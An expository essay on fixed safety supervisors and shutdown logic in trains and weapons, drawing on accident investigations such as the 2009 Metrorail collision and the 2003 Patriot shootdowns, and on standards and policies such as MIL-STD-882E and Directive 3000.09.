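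A track circuit fails dangerously if its receiver picks up a signal that has not come through the rails. According to Railway Age's *Metrorail signal failure prompts NTSB safety recommendations*, a transmitter produced a spurious signal that resembled a valid one and reached the receiver by an unintended path. The receiver reported the section of track as empty while a train was standing in it.

The system then let the second train approach at 55 mph. Lawrence Journal-World's *Feds* reports that the operator pulled the emergency brake when she saw the train ahead, but her train was still travelling at more than 40 mph when it hit. At that speed, it had over half the kinetic energy it had at 55 mph.

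The control system's rules worked as designed on a false input, so a more reliable on-board computer would have made no difference. A check against recent history could have helped, because a train that leaves one section must enter a neighbouring one. If a section changes from occupied to empty and no neighbouring section becomes occupied, the control system should treat the first as still occupied and raise an alarm. ASTM assigns this kind of consistency check to an input manager in an aircraft.

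After a near collision at Rosslyn in 2005, the Metro developed an improved test for track circuits but did not adopt it across the network. According to NRC's *June 2009 Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2011), a case study by the US nuclear regulator, the test would have identified the faulty circuit before the accident.

### The Cambrian line, 2017: a restart without its data

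The Cambrian lines in Wales were the first in Britain to use ETCS. In 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions protected level crossings where people would otherwise have had too little time to see a train coming. The line has no trackside signs for such restrictions, so drivers rely on the screen in the cab and on a weekly printed notice.

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the British rail accident investigators, reconstructs what happened:

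1. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train asked for a piece of movement authority that it had already given up and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre responded to the conflict by restarting, as its designers intended. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.
2. During a restart, a separate computer should send the speed restrictions to the radio block centre again. This time it didn't send those for the coast line.
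3. The signallers' display showed the restrictions as loaded, so the staff allowed trains to run.
4. The next morning three trains passed over the line, and their drivers reported nothing.
5. At about 10:02 a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with the information on his screen, and a technician then discovered that no train was receiving the restrictions.

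Nobody was hurt, but a person at the crossing who could see 150 m along the track would have had less than seven seconds to get clear of a train at 80 km/h, compared with 18 seconds at 30 km/h.

The designers had known that the upload needed an independent check to reach the required safety level, and had assigned it to the signallers. But the signallers could only check their display, and a single software failure affected both the upload and the display, so the check was not independent. Network Rail, which runs the track, and the independent safety assessor had both reviewed the design documents, but neither noticed that the documents did not define how the display would get correct data.

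The restart was a safe response, and trains stopped receiving movement authorities until it was over. The danger came when normal running resumed, because the radio block centre treated missing speed restrictions as if there were none and so set higher speed limits. After a restart, it should issue no authorities until it has received a complete list of restrictions, and it should accept an empty list as complete only if the sender confirms that it is empty. The same applies to a drone that reloads its geofence coordinates.

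RAIB recommended a technical solution that would remove the need for signallers to verify the upload. In a letter titled *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), the British rail regulator closed the two recommendations that RAIB had addressed to it.

### Southall, 1997: protection switched off

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train that was crossing its path. Seven people died. John Uff, who led the public inquiry, found that the driver had missed two caution signals before the red one.

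The train carried two systems that could have helped. The Automatic Warning System sounds a horn at caution signals and brakes if the driver does not respond, but staff had isolated it because of a fault. A trial version of automatic train protection, which supervises speed and braking much as ETCS does, was not switched on. The train still ran in passenger service at up to 125 mph.

Uff's inquiry and Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove both recommended full train protection over the simpler system Britain was then adopting, as Rail Delivery Group's *L2 L3 ETCS Principle Considerations for Driver Training* notes.

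A train with full protection still needs a way to switch it off, because a faulty ETCS computer can hold the brakes on and a train stuck in a tunnel has to be able to leave. According to ERA's *Isolation (IS)*, the driver can always isolate the ETCS equipment, but reconnecting it requires a special procedure to establish that it is safe to use. The equipment also signals to the rest of the train that it is isolated.

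Designers could use that signal to limit the train's speed automatically, since ETCS itself can no longer do so. ERA says only that other equipment may use the information. Without an automatic limit, the speed of an isolated train depends on operating rules and on the driver following them. A bypass that doesn't inconvenience the operator is also likely to stay in use too long, so a low speed limit would also encourage prompt repair.

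### Positive Train Control

In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal and hit a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Congress then required US railways to install the same kind of supervisor, called Positive Train Control (PTC), on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials. Railways had it working on all the required lines, about 57,500 miles of track, by the end of 2020.

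The law defines PTC as a system that must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, unauthorised entry into work zones, and movement through points left in the wrong position. Railways could choose their own technology if their systems worked together and the Federal Railroad Administration certified them. This made it easier to add PTC to existing signalling. ETCS instead prescribes the modes, messages and braking calculations in detail, so drivers and reviewers have the same state machine everywhere.

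The most widespread freight version finds a train's position mainly by satellite, compares it with an on-board track database, and warns the engineer before applying the brakes. Its stopping distance is harder to predict than a typical European train's, because an American freight train can be over two miles long and its weight and braking vary greatly.

PTC has the same main limitation as ETCS. It does not detect people on the track, and it generally cannot detect a car on a level crossing. US rules address the problem exposed at Southall. If PTC fails during a journey, the train may usually continue, but only under restrictions that include lower speeds.

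## Weapons

Wrongly shutting down a weapon can do more harm than the delay caused by wrongly braking a train, because an air-defence missile that stays on its launcher may let a real attack through. Unlike trains, weapons kill when they work correctly, so a supervisor has to prevent the wrong use of force without preventing all use of it. Holding fire is still usually the safer error, and engineers built fixed shutdown logic into weapons long before they added neural networks.

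### What the network proposes and what fixed rules permit

The learned component of a weapon may detect objects, track them, steer towards them or propose one as a target. In a sound design, the weapon can then use force only if every check in a fixed set of rules passes. A check that returns no result counts as failed.

| Fixed rule | What it checks | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Arming conditions | The weapon has really left its launcher and is far enough from its users | Whether the launch was justified |
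| No-fire zone | The aim point lies outside areas stored on a map | Whether the map is up to date |
| Time and area limits | The clock and the weapon's position | Whether civilians have arrived since the launch |
| Hold-fire | An operator has ordered the weapon not to engage | Whether the order is right |
| Abort | An operator has cancelled an engagement, or a check has failed after launch | Whether the weapon will come down harmlessly, unless someone has planned for it |
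| Self-deactivation | A set time has passed, or a battery has run down | Whether the remaining explosive is still dangerous |

Most of these checks need only a clock, a position and a stored map, so engineers can verify them the same way they verify the drone's fence. The checks determine where and when a weapon may act, but not who is at the aim point. Often only the learned component can estimate that.

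The stored data on protected sites can be wrong. In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American officials said their databases still listed the embassy at its old address, so the check against protected sites found nothing at the aim point. A no-fire zone needs a named person who keeps it current, and the weapon should not arm if its map is missing or too old.

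### Why a fuze needs two independent conditions

A fuze sets off a warhead. It may spend years in storage and transport without arming, and then has to arm within seconds of a launch. The US fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, and its NATO counterpart, STANAG 4187, require at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself. Each feature must be released by a different physical condition, and at least one of those conditions must arise only after the launch begins. The fuze must also stay unarmed until the weapon is a safe distance from the people who fired it.

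The standards require two conditions because an accident can easily produce something like one of them. Dropping a crate gives it a jolt a little like the jolt of a launch, but the crate doesn't then fly through the air.

If each feature fails once in 1,000 accidents and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. But if 1% of the first feature's failures have a cause that also defeats the second, both fail about 11 times in a million. MIL-STD-1316 sets a limit of one failure in a million before the arming sequence begins, so even a rare shared cause would push the failure rate above it.

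If the computer that runs the neural network also reported both arming conditions, a single fault could falsely indicate a launch. The network can add a further condition, such as having found a target, but it should never supply or replace either of the original two.

### How MIL-STD-882E sets the rigour

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a fuze from tests of its parts, but not for software. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, quotes the Pentagon's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, on this point. The standard instead considers how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. It defines five software control categories:

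| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect an error and step in |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazard |
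| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on acting on it |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety-related information |

The category and the severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5. An accident that could kill someone is catastrophic.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
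|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum safety work. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work beyond confirming that the software belongs at that index. A guide by the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), explains how to do these tasks.

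A neural network that could fire a weapon without a check would be in category 1, with an index of 1. Its developers would have to analyse its code, even though code reveals little about how a network behaves. Adding one independent supervisor moves the network to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard stays at 1. The network gets the less strict index of 2 only in category 3, where something else has to complete each command and every hazard has redundant protection. This is stricter than the civil aviation rule, which can allow a level C component under a level A supervisor.

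A military can still field a weapon whose developers skipped work the standard specifies. The developers must record the software's contribution to risk, which is high if they leave index 1 tasks undone, and a senior official can accept that risk. This process makes the omission visible and assigns responsibility for it.

The categories also help to judge a human operator's role. Suppose software displays a warning to an operator that a missile will hit in one minute unless the battery fires. The software does not directly control the launcher, but it is still in category 2 because the operator has to act at once on what it displays. Adding a person reduces the rigour required only if that person has the time and information to catch the software's mistakes.

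### What Directive 3000.09 requires when a limit is reached

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must complete an engagement within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. If the radio link has failed, the weapon can't obtain that input and must end the engagement.

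Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, notes that the area limit is new and that the previous edition, from 2012, limited only time. He also points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, but now only has to provide "sufficient confidence". The directive gives no number for either.

The designer also has to decide how the weapon detects that it is about to exceed a limit. A weapon that checks only when its time runs out checks too late, like a drone that starts braking only when it reaches the fence. If a weapon is allowed to act for ten minutes and needs up to 40 seconds to complete an engagement or break it off safely, it must not begin a new one after 9 minutes 20 seconds.

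Several other provisions bear directly on shutdown logic:

- Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions, and the system must show them its status.
- The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.
- After the first operational tests, each new or revised operating state needs further testing. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move between states, may require new tests of the whole system.
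- Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive states that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

The rule on the transition matrix is sensible, because one extra row in a state machine can open a path around every other safeguard. But another provision works against it by requiring tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms to correct bad behaviour. Rapid changes are easier to defend if they affect only the learned component and leave the supervisor unchanged, as on the X-62A.

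Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target equipment, not people. The Patriot air-defence system appears to fit that exemption, although it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's testing and design rules.

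The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel who believed that it did, and says he was wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency.

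### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text remained in force through 2025. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new edition.

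The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier's remote off switch would conflict with the second requirement, but a fixed onboard supervisor would not, as long as the supplier could not trigger it.

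Other documents suggest that the Pentagon wants weapons to act with less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine envisages a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be accurate, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems in the doctrine.

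On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves effort when nothing has changed, but somebody has to recognise which software updates are material, which is hard with a retrained network.

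A supervisor's record of trips is useful only if somebody reads it. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

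The number of such weapons is likely to grow. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### A legal failure rate for mines

Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, which have a rule with actual numbers. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. It requires two shutdown mechanisms:

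1. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the mine. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
2. A self-deactivation feature makes the mine inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

If a force scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup must therefore disable at least 990 of them, or 99%.

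The backup, which disables the mine when its battery runs flat, is a particularly sound way to shut it down. Unlike the first mechanism, it doesn't require the mine to do anything. It needs no signal, sensor or decision, and the mine can't return to service on a flat battery. The backup can still fail if the battery lasts longer than expected, for instance in the cold.

These limits are loose enough to test. If about 3,000 mines were tested without a failure, the result would support the one-in-1,000 limit with 95% confidence, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials). But the trials would have to cover the soils, temperatures and storage times of real use.

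Even a mine that meets both limits can kill a civilian during its first 30 days, because anyone who steps on it can set it off. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, and a clearance team can't safely assume that it has deactivated. The 1997 Ottawa Convention therefore bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that shut themselves down. The protocol's limits matter mainly for states outside that ban. These now include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which withdrew in 2025 or 2026.

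### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot system can detect, classify and engage aircraft and missiles with little human input. It used conventional software during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed that the missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence. Several safeguards should have prevented this:

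| Safeguard | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Coded radio replies that identify friendly aircraft | The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of reply |
| Rules for classifying a missile | They were broad enough to include an aircraft on an ordinary descent |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's main communications equipment had not arrived, so it was working largely on its own |
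| A human decision to fire | The crew had about a minute, and their training had not prepared them to recognise a false alarm |

The Patriot treated the aircraft as hostile because of its flight path. Only a positive radio reply could have vetoed that classification, and none arrived. An enemy missile, a broken transponder or a missing code could all produce the same silence, so no rule based on silence alone could tell them apart.

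The board also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But if it had been a real missile, waiting would have used up part of the one minute the crew had to respond.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crews had kept their launchers on standby since the first accident. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

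The standby setting was acting as an interlock, and the officer took the launchers off standby without realising that nothing else was preventing the missiles from firing. "Launchers ready" and "automatic firing" were each reasonable settings, but together they allowed the system to fire. A search through all combinations of settings would have found this one. A better design would turn off automatic firing whenever the launchers went to standby and require a separate, deliberate action to turn it back on.

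In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq. It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly and that the system's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war. The Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but Patriots in Iraq engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units.

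If every sortie had passed every unit, the units would have had about 2.5 million chances for an error, and even an error rate of around one in a million could have led to two shootdowns. The real number of chances was lower. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

### The Lohatlha gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing sector during a live exercise at South Africa's Lohatlha training ground. Its fire hit soldiers at neighbouring guns, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. A computer could aim the gun, and early press reports blamed the software. Writers on autonomous weapons still cite the accident as a robot's error.

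According to officials' 2008 summary, the military's inquiry found a mechanical cause. A pin had sheared in the mechanism that switches the gun between hand and motor drive, and the crew could no longer control where the barrels pointed.

The firing sector protected the neighbouring crews only while the aiming mechanism worked. If the barrels turned at 60° per second, they would swing 30° out of the sector in half a second, before most people could react to something so unexpected. Better aiming software would not have helped, because its commands would have gone through the same broken mechanism.

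A separate interlock could have prevented the deaths by cutting the firing circuit whenever the barrels pointed outside the sector. It would need its own sensor on the barrels to measure where they pointed, rather than relying on the commanded aim. Warships have long used such cut-outs to keep their guns from hitting their own structure. The interlock would work the same way whether a person, a computer or a broken pin had moved the gun.

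### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a rule-based stage that would check whether lethal action complied with the laws of war, rather than checking an angle as an interlock on a gun barrel does. He named it the ethical governor, after Watt's steam-engine governor, and set out the design in reports from 2007 onwards. He, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a working prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009).

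The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. Fire is suppressed unless the proposal passes every step:

1. The governor converts what the robot has perceived into logical statements, such as the type of target, its location and what surrounds it.
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come mainly from the laws of war. One violation is enough to suppress fire.
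3. It checks the obligations, which come from the orders and rules of engagement for that mission. If none of them calls for the attack, it suppresses fire.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and civilian buildings from each available way of carrying out the attack. If every option exceeds what the military importance of the target is taken to justify, it suppresses fire.
5. Only then does it give permission.

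Steps 2 and 3 can be written as a single condition. If F is the set of prohibitions and O the set of obligations, an attack a may go on to step 4 only if

a violates no rule in F, and at least one rule in O requires a.

Requiring an obligation is more unusual than checking prohibitions. A governor that only checked prohibitions would permit any attack its programmers had forgotten to forbid. Under Arkin's condition, the weapon does not fire if an obligation is missing, much as the "anything else" rows keep the drone's network from taking control. A missing prohibition can still lead to deaths. People can override the governor, and the design records who did so and why.

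The team demonstrated the prototype with a simulated uncrewed aircraft. One scenario was based on a 2006 case in which American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and held fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. The governor also suppressed fire. In another scenario, enemy vehicles were in a permitted zone near civilian buildings, and the governor searched for an option that kept the estimated harm within its limit.

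These simulations show that the logic follows its rules. The simulator supplied the identity of whatever the aircraft was looking at, so the simulations provide no evidence about whether a real robot could recognise a funeral.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, and other critics object that the inputs these supervisors need don't exist. The law of armed conflict defines a civilian as anyone who is not a member of the armed forces or another listed category. No sensor measures membership, and a fighter can look like a farmer with a rifle. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Neither harm nor advantage has a unit, and the military value of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plans for the following week.

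Arkin replies that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who are often frightened, angry or exhausted. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He also argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain. He proposes using such robots only in narrow situations alongside soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium until researchers show that the machines can do better than people.

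The comparison with soldiers is fair, but the governor still lacks the inputs it needs. Suppose a network labels fighters and civilians correctly 99% of the time, and one person in 100 in a town is a fighter. Among 10,000 people, it labels 99 of the 100 fighters correctly and mislabels 99 of the 9,900 civilians as fighters. Half the people it labels as fighters are civilians, and the governor's rules would treat them the same as actual fighters. The rules could require the network to be more confident, but its confidence is a poor guide to when it is wrong.

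Arkin's design is more convincing when its rules depend on physical inputs. A cemetery, a hospital or a border has coordinates, so a fixed rule can protect it. For those rules, the governor does the same job as a no-fire zone but keeps a better record of the reasons for its decisions. The rules about people and proportionality depend on judgements that have to come from outside the governor.

### When holding fire costs lives

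A supervisor for a missile-defence system can't assume that holding fire is safe. Suppose holding fire against a real missile would lead to 20 deaths on average, and shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill two people. To minimise expected deaths, the battery should fire when the odds that the object is a missile are better than 2 to 20, or 1 to 10.

The amount of evidence needed to reach the firing threshold depends on the ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft. In Iraq there was about one missile for every 4,600 friendly sorties. To raise the odds from 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 10, the radar evidence would have to be about 460 times likelier to come from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. In a war with one missile for every ten friendly aircraft, the odds would start at the threshold, and evidence that only slightly favoured a missile would be enough. A fixed rule suited to such a war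 would allow firing on far too little evidence in Iraq.

The calculation is crude because it counts only deaths and leaves out alternatives such as sending people to shelters, but it shows that engineers can't choose the best trip condition for a defensive weapon once and for all. Commanders can judge over hours or days whether a mass attack is likely and choose between a few verified settings. The machine can then make the decisions that must be made within seconds. The chosen setting should expire after a fixed time, so that a battery doesn't stay on its most aggressive setting because everyone forgot to change it.

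Defensive systems have an advantage because an independent physical measurement can often confirm that a target is a ballistic missile, which travels much faster than an aircraft and on a different path. The Tornado was harder to distinguish from a missile because an anti-radiation missile flies more like an aircraft.

### When the link is lost

An operator's abort command works only if the weapon receives it, and enemies jam radio links. Jamming is also one of the main reasons to put a neural network on a weapon, because the weapon can then continue to its target without a link. So the weapons that depend most on learned components are often the hardest for an operator to stop.

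Designers can make a weapon require a regular permission signal to continue its attack, so that it breaks off when the signal stops. This suits an attack on a fixed target that can wait until another day. But an enemy with a jammer could then stop every attack, and losing the signal might disarm a defensive weapon just when people need it. If the weapon instead continues until it receives an abort command, an enemy with a jammer can keep the operator from stopping it. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 partly addressed this by forbidding semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to select new targets after losing the link. The 2023 edition omits this sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit.

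When a weapon can't rely on its communications link, the limits have to be on board. A time limit is the most dependable because it needs only a clock. An area limit needs a position, and if the weapon loses its satellite signal and has no other good estimate, the rule should treat the position as invalid and end the engagement. A limit on the number of engagements stops a faulty weapon from repeating a mistake, though it can't prevent the first one.

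A weapon that abandons an attack in the air also needs somewhere to go. According to public descriptions, the Anglo-French cruise missile Storm Shadow can fly to a crash point if it can't identify its target and the risk to civilians is high. Planners have to choose the crash point before launch.

### Human judgement, fixed limits, or both

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that oversees the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also recommended that a person be able to supervise the weapon, and to intervene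 and deactivate it in time.

The United States and the United Kingdom rely more on human judgement and existing law. The British government's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which, like the American wording, can mean approval of each shot or a decision made well before launch. This flexibility is useful because a ship's defensive gun and a weapon searching a town need different rules. But such a flexible standard is hard to violate, and outsiders can't check whether the military complies without access to its reviews. Human Rights Watch wants those reviews to be transparent and waivers to be rare. It also wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

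Others think that well-chosen limits can be enough. Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that even a weapon unable to tell fighters from civilians could be lawful if confined to an area without civilians, such as a remote desert or the open sea. The argument is sound as long as the area stays free of civilians. A commander has to establish this before launch, and it becomes less certain the longer the weapon stays active.

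Fixed limits are probably sufficient where they exclude civilians and a physical measurement can identify the target, as with a defensive gun on a warship that fires only at objects approaching at missile speed. In a town, fixed limits can cap how many people a weapon kills in error, but they can't prevent it from attacking the wrong people. A person therefore has to judge each target there, and needs enough time and a source of information other than the network.

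If an operator needs two minutes to examine a proposed target properly, one operator can judge 30 an hour. If the network proposes 300 an hour, the operator has 12 seconds for each and will mostly approve targets without examining them properly. A fixed rule could prevent this by limiting how quickly the network may submit proposals and rejecting any that the operator has not examined before a deadline.
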